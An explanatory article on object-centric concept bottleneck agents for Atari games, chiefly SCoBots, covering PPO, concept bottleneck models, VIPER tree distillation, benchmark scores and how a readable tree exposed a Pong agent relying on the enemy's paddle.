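# Object-centric concept bottlenecks for reinforcement learning agents

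## Policies, concept bottlenecks and lists of objects

An object-centric concept bottleneck is a way of building an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or steers a robot, so that people can follow how it makes decisions. The agent first reduces what it observes to a short list of named facts about objects, such as the height of the ball or the distance between the ball and the paddle. The component that chooses the action receives only those facts. The design combines reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, with the concept bottleneck model, a type of image classifier that computes its answer from quantities a person can name.

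Most agents that learn from images have no layer of named facts. They pass pixels through a neural network whose internal numbers are unlabelled, so an engineer can't easily tell why the agent moved up rather than down. With a layer of named facts, the engineer can read the facts, correct them, and delete any that the agent wrongly relies on. It is less clear how much the layer reduces performance and whether it works outside simple games. Researchers have run most of the experiments on Atari games, and have mostly given the agent near-perfect lists of objects, so it didn't have to find the objects in an image.

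### How an agent learns Pong

Pong is table tennis reduced to two paddles and a ball. In the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, a standard research version of the game, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. Reinforcement learning treats the game as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks one of a fixed set of actions. The game then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. Pong has six actions, all joystick and button commands, but the paddle can only move up, move down or stay still. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, −1 when it gets past the agent's, and 0 on every other step. Play ends when one side has 21 points, so the final score lies between −21 and 21.

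An agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024), a paper on concept-based agents, gives the standard definition, in which a policy maps each state to a probability for each action and the agent looks for the policy that yields the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point 60 steps away counts for about 0.55 of a point now.

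The value of a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy:

V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same sum when the agent takes action a in state s, regardless of its policy, and follows the policy from then on. Suppose the ball is heading for the top of the screen while the agent's paddle is near the bottom. V is low because the agent will probably lose the point, but Q for "up" is higher than Q for "down". With exact Q-values, the agent could play by taking the action with the highest one. In practice, it has to estimate them from experience, which is difficult in Pong because the −1 for a missed ball arrives some time after the moves that left the paddle in the wrong place.

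Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, is the training algorithm behind most of the agents in this literature. It runs the current policy for a while and stores the states, actions and rewards. A separate network, the critic, estimates V. For each stored action PPO then estimates the advantage A, which is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. The stored data came from the old policy, though, and become a poor guide once the new policy has moved far away from it. PPO therefore takes the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of each action and maximises the average of

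min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated limits and ε is a small number, often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, pushing it further earns nothing. PPO makes several passes over the batch, throws it away and collects a new one. The method works for any policy whose output changes smoothly with its weights, so it can train a network that reads a list of concepts as readily as one that reads pixels.

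### Forcing a prediction through concepts

A radiologist grading knee arthritis from an x-ray first looks for signs such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, then bases the grade on them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers that work in the same order. A predictor g takes the image x and outputs k concept values, ĉ = g(x). A predictor f takes only those values and outputs the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the image can affect the answer only through k named numbers. Their x-ray model had ten concepts, which radiologists had scored by hand. Their bird model chose among 200 species using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

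Training requires examples that carry labels for the concepts as well as for the answer, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts from images while f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, and the two predictors meet only when the finished model is in use. Sequential training fits g in the same way but then trains f on g's predictions, errors included, so that f can adapt to the concepts that g tends to get wrong. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over all training examples,

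L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C measures the error in each concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept errors. When λ is near zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the concepts. When λ is very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Researchers who train agents face a similar choice between staged training, which fits the components one after another and freezes the earlier ones, and joint training, which lets reward change the concepts.

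The loss in accuracy depended on the task. On x-rays, all three modes did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 on a grade from 0 to 3, against 0.44 for the ordinary network. On birds, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the images, the joint model 19.9%, and the independent and sequential models about 24%. The joint model recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the task reshape the concepts.

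It also put intervention at risk, and intervention is what makes a bottleneck useful. Intervening means replacing a predicted concept value with its true value while the model runs, then letting f recompute the answer. When Koh and colleagues corrected just two concepts per x-ray, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained the most when they corrected all ten, presumably because its f had learned from true values. But in a joint model with λ at only 0.01, corrections made the answers slightly worse. The units were still named after the concepts, but f had come to depend on values that no longer matched those names. An intervention of this kind changes a number inside the model, not anything in the world, so correcting the value for knee swelling can improve the answer even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, as long as f has learned to use it.

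Koh and colleagues also tested the models on images with a misleading clue. In the training images, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rose to 63%, against 48% for the joint bottleneck. They called this a toy experiment and did not expect just any set of concepts to give the same protection. That caution applies at least as much to agents.

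The term has broadened since 2020. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. They divide the old g into an encoder that turns the input into an internal representation and a mapping from that representation to the concepts. They also separate semantics, the choice of concepts and their meanings, from grounding, the detection of those concepts in data. In Pong, choosing "ball height" as a concept is semantics, and finding the ball on the screen is grounding. The distinction helps in judging experiments on agents, many of which simply assume that grounding is solved.

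Concept bottleneck models assume that once the concepts are known, the input must hold no further information about the answer, a condition Knab and colleagues state formally. If the concept set leaves something out, either performance suffers or the concept values carry the missing information in hidden form, a fault known as leakage. Adding concepts helps but makes the model harder to interpret.

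### Why a list of attributes cannot steer a paddle

Formally, the step from classifier to agent is small. The image becomes the state, the answer becomes the action, and the policy takes the form π(s) = f(g(s)). But an agent needs a different kind of concept. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024), which introduced the SCoBots agent design, points out that research on concept bottlenecks has concentrated on image classification, where the concepts are attributes of objects, whereas an agent has to reason about relations between objects that move and interact.

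Whether a wing is black doesn't depend on what else is in the photograph, and it won't change a second later. In Pong, however, an agent that knows the ball is 116 pixels from the top of the screen can't tell whether to move up or down unless it also knows where the paddle is. It also needs to know which way the ball is moving. The ball and the paddles can occupy the same positions in two frames while the ball is approaching the agent in one and moving away in the other. A bottleneck that holds only current positions gives f identical inputs for both frames, so f has to return identical action probabilities. This violates the assumption in Knab and colleagues' survey, and training can't fix it. Agents that work from pixels have the same problem, and the usual remedy is to feed them the last four frames instead of one.

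Missing relations need not hurt the score, because f can learn to compute them. Given the heights of the ball and the paddle, for example, a neural network can easily learn to subtract one from the other. But missing relations do make the policy harder to read. A decision tree that compares one quantity at a time with a threshold can only approximate "the ball is lower than the paddle" with a long series of tests on the two heights. If the difference between the heights is itself a concept, the tree needs only one test.

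Concept labels are also harder to obtain in reinforcement learning. A classifier learns from a fixed set of images that people can annotate once, but an agent produces its own data, and the states it visits change as it improves. Ye and colleagues note that the standard way to train a concept predictor alongside a policy requires concept labels for every state the agent visits, often millions of them.

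### One frame as a table

An object list is an alternative to pixels that makes relations and motion easy to compute. It has one row for each object on the screen, containing that object's properties. OCAtari is a widely used software package that produces such lists for Atari games. Its *RAM extraction mode* records each object's category, horizontal and vertical coordinates, width, height, position one step earlier and movement since then. It also records an orientation where the game has one and flags items that belong to the score display.

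The frame below shows a game of Pong when the ball first moves, before the agent has moved its paddle. The positions, sizes and colours come from the source code of JAXAtari, a re-implementation of the Atari games, so other versions may differ by a few pixels. Heights are measured downwards from the top of the screen.

| Object | x | y | Width | Height | Previous (x, y) | Movement (x, y) | Colour (red, green, blue) |
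|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's paddle | 140 | 96 | 4 | 16 | (140, 96) | (0, 0) | 92, 186, 92 |
| Enemy's paddle | 16 | 115 | 4 | 16 | (16, 115) | (0, 0) | 213, 130, 74 |
| Ball | 77 | 116 | 2 | 4 | (78, 115) | (−1, +1) | 236, 236, 236 |

A colour frame of Pong has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. JAXAtari's object version of the same frame has 14 numbers, with four for each paddle, four for the ball, and two for the scores. Relational concepts, which are computed from the properties of one or more objects, can be calculated from these numbers with a line of arithmetic. Measured from the top of the frame, the ball's centre is at 118 and the centre of the player's paddle is at 104, so the ball is 14 pixels lower than the paddle. The ball's horizontal movement is negative, so it is travelling left, away from the agent, which still has time to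 move its paddle into place.

A list also fixes in advance what counts as an object. JAXAtari's list for Pong has no row for the walls that the ball bounces off. This does little harm, because the walls never move. In a maze game such as MsPacman, an agent with no information about the walls would struggle.

### Object lists from game memory, and altered games

Atari games became the usual test bed for reinforcement learning because they are varied and need little compute. More important here, the original console stored the whole state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. Ankesh Anand and colleagues showed in 2019 that many of those bytes hold the positions of particular objects, and OCAtari built on this by working out which bytes encode which properties in each game. It can therefore produce ground-truth lists of objects, taken from the game's memory rather than from an image.

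Reading object positions from the game's memory is fast and nearly exact, although Ye and colleagues mention a small amount of noise in the positions for Boxing. It can also be better than detecting objects in the image, because memory still holds the position of an object that flickers off for a frame or passes behind another one. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments assume a pretrained object extractor exists and supply the agent with OCAtari's lists. A good score in these experiments is therefore evidence about how well the agent chooses actions from objects, but not about how well it finds the objects.

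One weakness of the standard games is that they never vary. In JAXAtari's Pong, the enemy's paddle moves two pixels towards the height of the ball on seven of every eight steps, so it is nearly always level with the ball. An agent that tracks the enemy can therefore earn the same score as one that tracks the ball, and only a changed game will show which one an agent tracks. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides 50 such changes across 16 games. Some alter colours, and some alter the dynamics, for instance by adding gravity. Others replace the reward, or remove enemies or hazards so that an agent can learn one skill at a time.

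Because the games' source code is not public, HackAtari changes them by overwriting memory while they run. In Freeway, where the player crosses lanes of traffic, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. In Pong, the height of the enemy's paddle is stored in both byte 21 and byte 50, but the game rewrites byte 50 at every step, so only a change to byte 21 has any effect. In the Pong variant Lazy Enemy, the enemy stands still after returning the ball. HackAtari compares the ball's position with its previous one to tell which way it is moving, and while the ball travels towards the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the enemy's paddle to the height at which it last touched the ball.

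The altered games do not appear to be merely harder than the originals. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues had people practise on the originals and then play nine of the variants. Their average scores rose on all but a version of Boxing with one usable arm, while the scores of PPO agents fell on all nine. Each human average may rest on as few as three players, and scores varied widely between players, so the sizes of the gains deserve little weight. Still, people had no general difficulty carrying their skill over to the variants.

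### Scores relative to a human player

A score of 500 is poor in one Atari game and excellent in another. To compare games, researchers rescale each score so that 0 stands for random play and 1, or 100%, for a human reference:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Values above 1 mean that the agent beat the human reference, and negative values mean that it did worse than random button presses. The score depends heavily on which humans serve as the reference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a later study that uses HackAtari, lists two references for the game Amidar. Expert players scored 7,127.7 points, against 5.8 for random play in the same data. The non-experts in the study's own user test scored 114.58, against 1.62 for random play. An agent with 500 points would score 0.07 against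 the experts and 4.41 against the non-experts.

Ye and colleagues compare an agent's reward with that of a PPO agent trained on ground-truth concepts. Their percentages therefore measure how much reward is lost by having to learn the concepts, and cannot be compared with the human-normalised scores that some other papers on concept-based agents report.

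## How SCoBots chain objects, relations and actions

Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, choose their actions from named facts about objects and the relations between them. Delfosse and colleagues presented them in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Earlier agents had used readable logical rules, and other researchers had used concept bottlenecks in groups of interacting agents. SCoBots extend the concept bottleneck by putting two in a row. The first is a list of objects with their properties, and the second is a list of relations computed from those objects.

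### From frames to an action

Delfosse and colleagues write the policy as a chain of three functions, ω, μ and ρ:

sₜ —ω→ Ωₜ —μ→ Γₜ —ρ→ aₜ

The state sₜ consists of the last few frames of the game. The object extractor ω turns these frames into a list of objects, Ωₜ. The relation extractor μ applies a fixed set of functions, F, to that list and outputs the relational concepts, Γₜ. The action selector ρ then maps Γₜ to an action aₜ. The policy is therefore π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s))). Together, ω and μ correspond to the concept predictor g in the image classifiers of Koh and colleagues, and ρ corresponds to f.

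For each object, Ωₜ holds the properties that OCAtari records, such as its category, size, and current and previous coordinates, along with its most common colour. F contains these functions:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Directed distance (D) | Two objects | Horizontal and vertical gap between them, with a plus or minus sign |
| Euclidean distance (ED) | Two objects | Straight-line distance |
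| Trajectory | Two objects | Point on one object's path that lies closest to the other object |
| Centre | Two objects | Midpoint of the shortest line between them |
| Velocity | One object | Horizontal and vertical movement since the last step |
| Speed | One object | Pixels moved since the last step |
| Colour | One object | Name of a basic colour, such as red |
| Nearest k | All objects of one category | Only the k objects closest to the player |

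F can also include the identity function, which copies a property into Γₜ unchanged, so the action selector can use the paddle's height as well as its distance from the ball. The action selector receives no information other than Γₜ. At least one earlier concept-based agent could let unnamed signals bypass its concepts, but Delfosse and colleagues left that option out to keep SCoBots readable.

People write the functions in F in advance, and these functions have no weights to train. In the main experiments, OCAtari extracted the objects from the game's memory, so ω needed no training either and only ρ was trained. This is the simplest form of staged training. Because reward can't change how μ computes the distance between the ball and the paddle, that number can't come to encode hidden information, as a jointly trained concept can. If the policy needs a relation that F doesn't compute, reward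 can't add it, so someone has to notice the gap and write the function, although Delfosse and colleagues suggest that a language model could also provide functions.

### One Pong decision, layer by layer

Delfosse and colleagues published part of the decision tree that one of their agents used to play Pong. The example below follows a single decision down to that tree, using the tree's real thresholds and illustrative coordinates. As before, heights are measured down from the top of the screen.

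| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Frames, sₜ | The ball is near the top right and still rising. The player's paddle is much lower. |
| Object list, Ωₜ | Ball at (116, 36), previously (112, 39). Player's paddle at (140, 112), previously the same. Enemy's paddle at (16, 38), previously (16, 41). |
| Relational concepts, Γₜ | D(Ball, Player) = (24, 76). D(Enemy, Player) = (124, 74). Velocity of the ball = (4, −3). Speed of the ball = 5. Height of the player's paddle = 112, copied from the list. |
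| Action, aₜ | Up |

D subtracts the first object's coordinates from the second's, the order that fits the published trees for both Pong and Skiing. The vertical part of D(Ball, Player) is 112 − 36 = 76, so the paddle is 76 pixels below the ball. The real Γₜ is longer because μ applies each two-object function to every pair of objects.

The published branch shows six tests, all of which pass, and ends in the action "up". Four of them check whether the vertical part of D(Ball, Player), which is 76, is greater than −3, 58, 63 and 72. Another checks whether the paddle's height, which is 112, is at most 116. The last checks whether the vertical part of D(Enemy, Player), which is 74, is greater than 8.

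Four of the tests concern the same distance, so only the strictest of them matters. Under the shortened branch, the agent moves up if its paddle is more than 72 pixels below the ball, no lower than 116 on the screen, and more than 8 pixels below the enemy's paddle. Moving up is clearly right in this state, but the explanation that Delfosse and colleagues printed beside the branch mentions only the enemy's paddle, and the agent's reliance on the enemy turned out to be a fault.

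### Why the action selector has to be a tree

Even if the object extractor were a neural network that nobody understands, people could still inspect the agent by comparing the object list with the screen. The action selector is harder to check because its output, such as "up", doesn't show why the agent chose that action. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, therefore concludes that the action selector must itself be interpretable, for example a decision tree or a set of rules.

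Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning because PPO makes many small changes to a policy's weights, whereas replacing one test in a tree changes its behaviour abruptly. Delfosse and colleagues therefore first train ρ as a small neural network, then distil it into a tree. The network has two layers of 64 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave other inputs unchanged. They train it with PPO on the relational concepts, using nearly the same settings as for an image-based agent but a higher initial learning rate.

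To support this plan, they cite a 2022 proof by Çağlar Aytekin that any ReLU network is equivalent to some decision tree. Each unit is either on or off, and once a tree has tested which units are on, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic. But this equivalent tree would be of little use to a reader. Its tests would compare weighted sums of all the concepts with a threshold, and 128 units allow up to 2¹²⁸ on/off patterns, even if far fewer occur. The tree that SCoBots use tests one concept at a time and only approximates the network, with an accuracy that depends on the distillation.

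### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

The obvious way to copy a policy is to record the network playing and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. This tends to fail once the tree plays by itself. A small mistake leads to a state that the network never visited, so the tree has no example to follow, and it makes further mistakes. An older algorithm, DAGGER, lets the tree play and then labels the states it reaches with the actions that the network would have taken. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, kept this loop but gave more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. Their algorithm, VIPER, is the one that SCoBots use. It repeats four steps:

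1. Play several games, with the network in control in the first round and the latest tree in control afterwards.
2. Label every state reached with the network's action, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, picking each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree by choosing one test after another.

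At the end, VIPER returns the best tree from all the rounds. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V and Q are the network's values. This is the difference between following the network and taking the worst action instead. In Pong, w is small while the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to undo a bad move. It is large just before the ball arrives.

Bastani and colleagues use a small made-up problem to show why the weights matter. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A turn-off near the left end leads to the full reward, and the right end gives slightly less. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the turn-off, but it misses the turn-off and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere. Counting disagreements would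 rank the left-going policy higher, while weighting them ranks the right-going policy higher.

A network trained with PPO outputs action probabilities, not Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of an action's probability as its Q-value. If the network gives its preferred action a probability of 0.98 and the least likely action 0.01, VIPER gives the state a weight of ln(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, the weight is about 0.3, and VIPER is about 16 times less likely to pick the state. For SCoBots, the weight therefore measures how strongly the network prefers one action over another, which is only a proxy for how many points depend on the choice.

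In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored a perfect 21, the same as the network it copied. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes. The inputs were the position and motion of the ball and the player's paddle, but not the distance between them. Some of the nodes probably approximated that distance.

Later work has questioned how much the weights help when trees are small enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compared VIPER with a method close to plain DAGGER on cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. With trees at most eight tests deep, VIPER scored 480 out of 500 and the other method scored 476. Hector Kohler and colleagues had also found no advantage for VIPER's sampling.

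### What the copy can lose

Distillation can lower the score. In a simulated running task, Bastani and colleagues copied a network that scored 4,189 into a tree that scored 4,014, even with 9,757 nodes. Their perfect scores on cart-pole came from an older version that ended after 200 steps. On the current version, which lasts 500 steps and varies more, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* measured 457 for VIPER trees at most five tests deep, and cites another group that measured 367. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree extracted this way performs poorly whenever a tree is a poor approximation of the original policy.

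A copy can also contain faults that don't affect its score. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the enemy's paddle, and VIPER produced a 31-node tree that never missed the ball in testing. They then used a theorem prover to check every starting position within a set region, and it found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss. The original network didn't fail from that position. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, and the prover found no further failures. Distillation introduced the fault but also made it possible to find and fix, because such a check is practical for a tree but very slow for a neural network. The check requires exact equations for how the game behaves, which Bastani and colleagues didn't have for Atari Pong.

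The tree may also be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, still don't offer the best balance between size and performance. Delfosse and colleagues show selected branches of the SCoBots trees in the main text and appendix, but don't report node counts or depths. They mention shallower trees as future work.

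The branches shown for other games are harder to follow than the one for Pong. The excerpt for Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, contains ten tests and ends with the chicken standing still. Half of the tests concern distances between two cars, such as whether car 4 is at most 32 pixels to the right of car 1. Each test is easy to understand, but it is hard to see why the chicken's decision to step forward should depend on it, so a tree made of readable concepts can still be hard to understand as a whole.

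### Scores on nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games, with 20 million frames per game and three training runs for each type of agent. They compared SCoBots with a standard convolutional network that learned from images and was also trained with PPO. They saved the best version from each run and tested it on 20 further games. SCoBots came in unguided and guided versions. For the guided ones, a person had pruned concepts and, in Kangaroo and Skiing, added rewards. The table gives average scores. "Older version" refers to the image-based network on an earlier release of the games.

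| Game | Image-based network | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Image-based network, older version | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 10,433 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 51.4 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 13,297 | 52 | 3,035 |
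| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 20.9 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 1,262 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −22,983 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

SCoBots reportedly do at least as well as the image-based network on all nine games and slightly better on five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. The results for the unguided agents, which had no human help, are broadly consistent with this. They are ahead on seven games, level on Skiing and slightly behind on Freeway. The guided agent, however, is well behind on Boxing, with 69.0 against 90.3. Some of the leads are also small compared with the differences between runs. In Bowling, for example, the standard deviation is about 40 points for both the unguided SCoBot and the image-based network. An agent can also beat the network and still play poorly.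 In Seaquest, the guided agent's 2,411 points amount to a human-normalised score of only 0.12.

The paper's table doesn't specify whether these raw scores came from using the small network or the tree distilled from it as the action selector. Delfosse and colleagues chart the two separately and conclude that both can match the image-based network.

The image-based network was a weak baseline on some games. On the older release, the same kind of network scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, about 5 and 17 times as much as on the newer one. The newer release is harder because it repeats the agent's last action on a quarter of the steps instead of carrying out the new one. Delfosse and colleagues also changed the training. On the older release they clipped rewards, cutting large ones down to 1, as is usual for networks of this kind. On the newer one they trained SCoBots without clipping,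 and did the same with the image-based network to keep the comparison even. A single reward in Kangaroo can be worth hundreds of points. In Freeway, where each reward is one point, the network scored the same on both releases. Clipping may therefore explain much of the gap, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the change of release. SCoBots have no published scores on the older release, so nobody can tell how they would compare with the network at its best.

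SCoBots also started with object data, whereas the image-based network had to learn to find the objects. The bottleneck may therefore reduce performance even when the scores are equal, because SCoBots' better input could have offset the loss. Delfosse and colleagues did add artificial errors to the object data in a separate test.

### Removing the relations

Comparing agents with the same object data is more informative about the bottleneck itself. Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation extractor and let the action selector work directly from the objects' properties. Without the extractor, agents with a neural action selector did noticeably worse on only one of the nine games, Seaquest, while agents with a decision tree did worse on six.

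This fits the earlier point that a network can compute a missing distance itself, while a tree can only approximate it with many tests. In Pong, the tree has to divide the paddle's 156-pixel range of heights into strips and use a separate threshold for the ball's height in each. If it may misjudge which of the two is higher only when they are within 8 pixels of each other, it needs about ten strips, which takes roughly 19 tests instead of one. A tree of limited size soon runs out of tests if it has to do this for several pairs of objects.

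Relations therefore matter mainly because the last step has to be readable. When a network chooses the action, a plain list of objects is usually enough for a good score. Even then, people can't prune a relation or base an added reward on it if it exists only inside the network.

Seaquest was the only game in which the neural agents needed the relations, yet according to the appendix, Delfosse and colleagues pruned every relational function from the guided agent for that game. They kept only categories, positions, previous positions and orientations. That agent scored 2,411, more than twice as much as the unguided agent with all the relations. They don't explain the difference, but perhaps Seaquest has so many objects that a full set of relations gives the policy too many inputs to learn from.

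### Crowded screens, mazes and platforms

The number of relations grows quickly with the number of objects. Three objects form 3 pairs and 20 objects form 190, and μ applies every two-object function to each pair at every step. Delfosse and colleagues computed these values one after another on an ordinary processor. Unguided SCoBots trained on Pong in 7 hours 41 minutes, while the image-based network took 10 hours 55 minutes. On Seaquest, they took more than 25 hours and the network took just under 11. Guided agents needed less than 9 hours on Seaquest because they had far fewer concepts to compute.

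On average, guided agents trained in about 7.6 hours, the image-based network in 10.8 and unguided agents in 12.5. SCoBots therefore trained faster than image-based agents only when a person had pruned the concepts. These times depend on OCAtari's ready-made object lists, and detecting the objects in images would take longer. Delfosse and colleagues expect that running the calculations in parallel on a graphics processor, or attending only to relevant objects, would save time.

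Faster computation wouldn't supply information that a list of objects leaves out. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of the maze in MsPacman. A ghost behind a wall may be 10 pixels away in a straight line but far away along the corridors, and none of the functions in F captures the difference. Delfosse and colleagues mention path-finding algorithms as a possible source of concepts that would, and call extending the approach to maze and platform games an important step for future work.

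## What readable policies revealed in Pong, Kangaroo and Skiing

The last test in the published Pong branch compares the heights of the two paddles, which an agent shouldn't need to do if it only has to return the ball. This comparison led Delfosse and colleagues to a fault that they believe nobody had noticed in Pong before. In their reading, the tree positioned the agent's paddle according to the enemy's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

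### The enemy's paddle as a stand-in for the ball

This shortcut works because the enemy follows the ball with only a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle every ten frames. Their Pearson correlation, which is 100% when one height rises linearly with the other, was 99.6%. The Spearman and Kendall correlations, which compare only rank order, were 99.5% and 96.4%.

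The SCoBots paper suggests that in Pong the enemy may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen. That explanation makes sense for an agent that works from images, but it is weaker for SCoBots, which received the ball's position from the game's memory.

The branch alone is weak evidence that the agent ignored the ball, because most of the tests in the branch concern the ball's distance from the player's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues still labelled the branch a misalignment on their poster. The ball and the enemy are nearly always at the same height, so a reader can't tell from one branch which of them matters more over a whole game.

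An altered game can distinguish between the two. In the No Enemy variant, the enemy still plays, but its paddle is invisible. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained on the original Pong on this variant, without further training. The image-based agents and the SCoBots had both beaten the enemy comfortably in the original, but here their scores fell to the level of random play. Image-based agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values directly, dropped similarly.

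Delfosse and colleagues call this fault goal misalignment, meaning that an agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. An earlier example comes from the platform game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the end. In Pong it is less clear that the goal itself was wrong. The agent may have learned to return the ball, as intended, but used a cue to locate it that stops working when the enemy disappears.

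### What an importance map cannot show

An importance map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Before the test with the hidden enemy, maps for the PPO and DQN agents had highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the enemy's paddle. This looked sensible, because a good player needs to know where the ball is heading, where its own paddle is and how to aim past the enemy's.

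But an agent that copies the enemy's height would also produce a highlight on the enemy. The map shows that a region matters but not how the agent uses it, so the same highlight fits both a good reason and a bad one. A relational tree shows the quantity the agent uses (the vertical distance between the paddles), the threshold (8 pixels) and the action that follows (up). A reader can then see that the agent moves its paddle up because the opponent's paddle is higher, which is not a good reason to move up.

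Reading the tree gave researchers the idea of hiding the enemy. The tree couldn't confirm the fault in the image-based agents, which have no tree, and anyone who thought of that test could have exposed the fault without one. But researchers had been training agents on Pong for about a decade, and nothing in the maps had suggested trying it.

### Pruning the enemy

A person can prune a SCoBot by deleting objects, their properties or relational functions, by stopping a function from being applied to a particular pair of objects, or by removing redundant actions. In Pong, the narrowest fix would be to delete the vertical distance between the two paddles. That might not be enough, because a network that still receives both vertical positions can recompute the distance. Delfosse and colleagues instead removed the enemy paddle from the object list and retrained the agent.

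The repaired agent did as well as the unguided one on the original game, and it could also play No Enemy. Training took about two hours less. The agent has no information about its opponent, but it wins by returning steep shots that the enemy struggles to reach. Removing the enemy from its inputs therefore did not measurably hurt its performance here, though a stronger player might use the enemy's position to aim.

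Pruning can also remove concepts the agent needs. This may have happened in Boxing, where the guided agent did much worse than the unguided one. According to the appendix, Delfosse and colleagues pruned previous positions, speed and velocity from the guided agent, which left it with current positions and distances but no direct information about which way the opponent was moving. They don't offer this explanation, but it would account for a large loss in a game about timing punches. A person who prunes concepts needs to know the game well and should compare the result with an agent that kept them all.

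### Rewards made from concepts

Pruning can't help when the game's own reward is the problem. For such cases, Delfosse and colleagues add a second reward, a weighted sum of the relational concepts g in Γₜ:

R_exp(Γₜ) = Σ α_g · g

The weight α_g is positive for concepts the person wants to encourage and negative for those they want to discourage. For example, if the vertical gap between the ball and the paddle has a weight of −0.01, a 50-pixel gap would reduce the reward at that step by 0.5.

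Pong is difficult because an untrained agent rarely scores. To beat the enemy, it usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle, which sends the ball off steeply. Those 6 pixels are out of a range of 156, and the enemy still catches about 22% of these shots, so each attempt has about a 6/156 × 0.78, or 3%, chance of success. At roughly 60 steps per attempt, the agent needs about 2,000 steps to win a point, and Delfosse and colleagues measured 2,230. With an added reward for staying level with the ball, a new agent won a point about every 820 steps. They observed that agents trained this way didn't rely on the enemy, so the added reward was a second way to fix the misalignment.

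**Skiing.** A skier has to pass between pairs of flags on the way down a slope. At each step the agent loses between 3 and 7 points for the time that has passed, and only at the end does the game pay a large reward for the number of gates passed. An agent therefore has great difficulty learning which of its many moves earned that reward. Delfosse and colleagues added this signal, where D is the distance to a flag and V the skier's velocity:

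R_exp = Σ over both flags of [D(Player, flag)ₜ − D(Player, flag)ₜ₋₁] + V(Player).y

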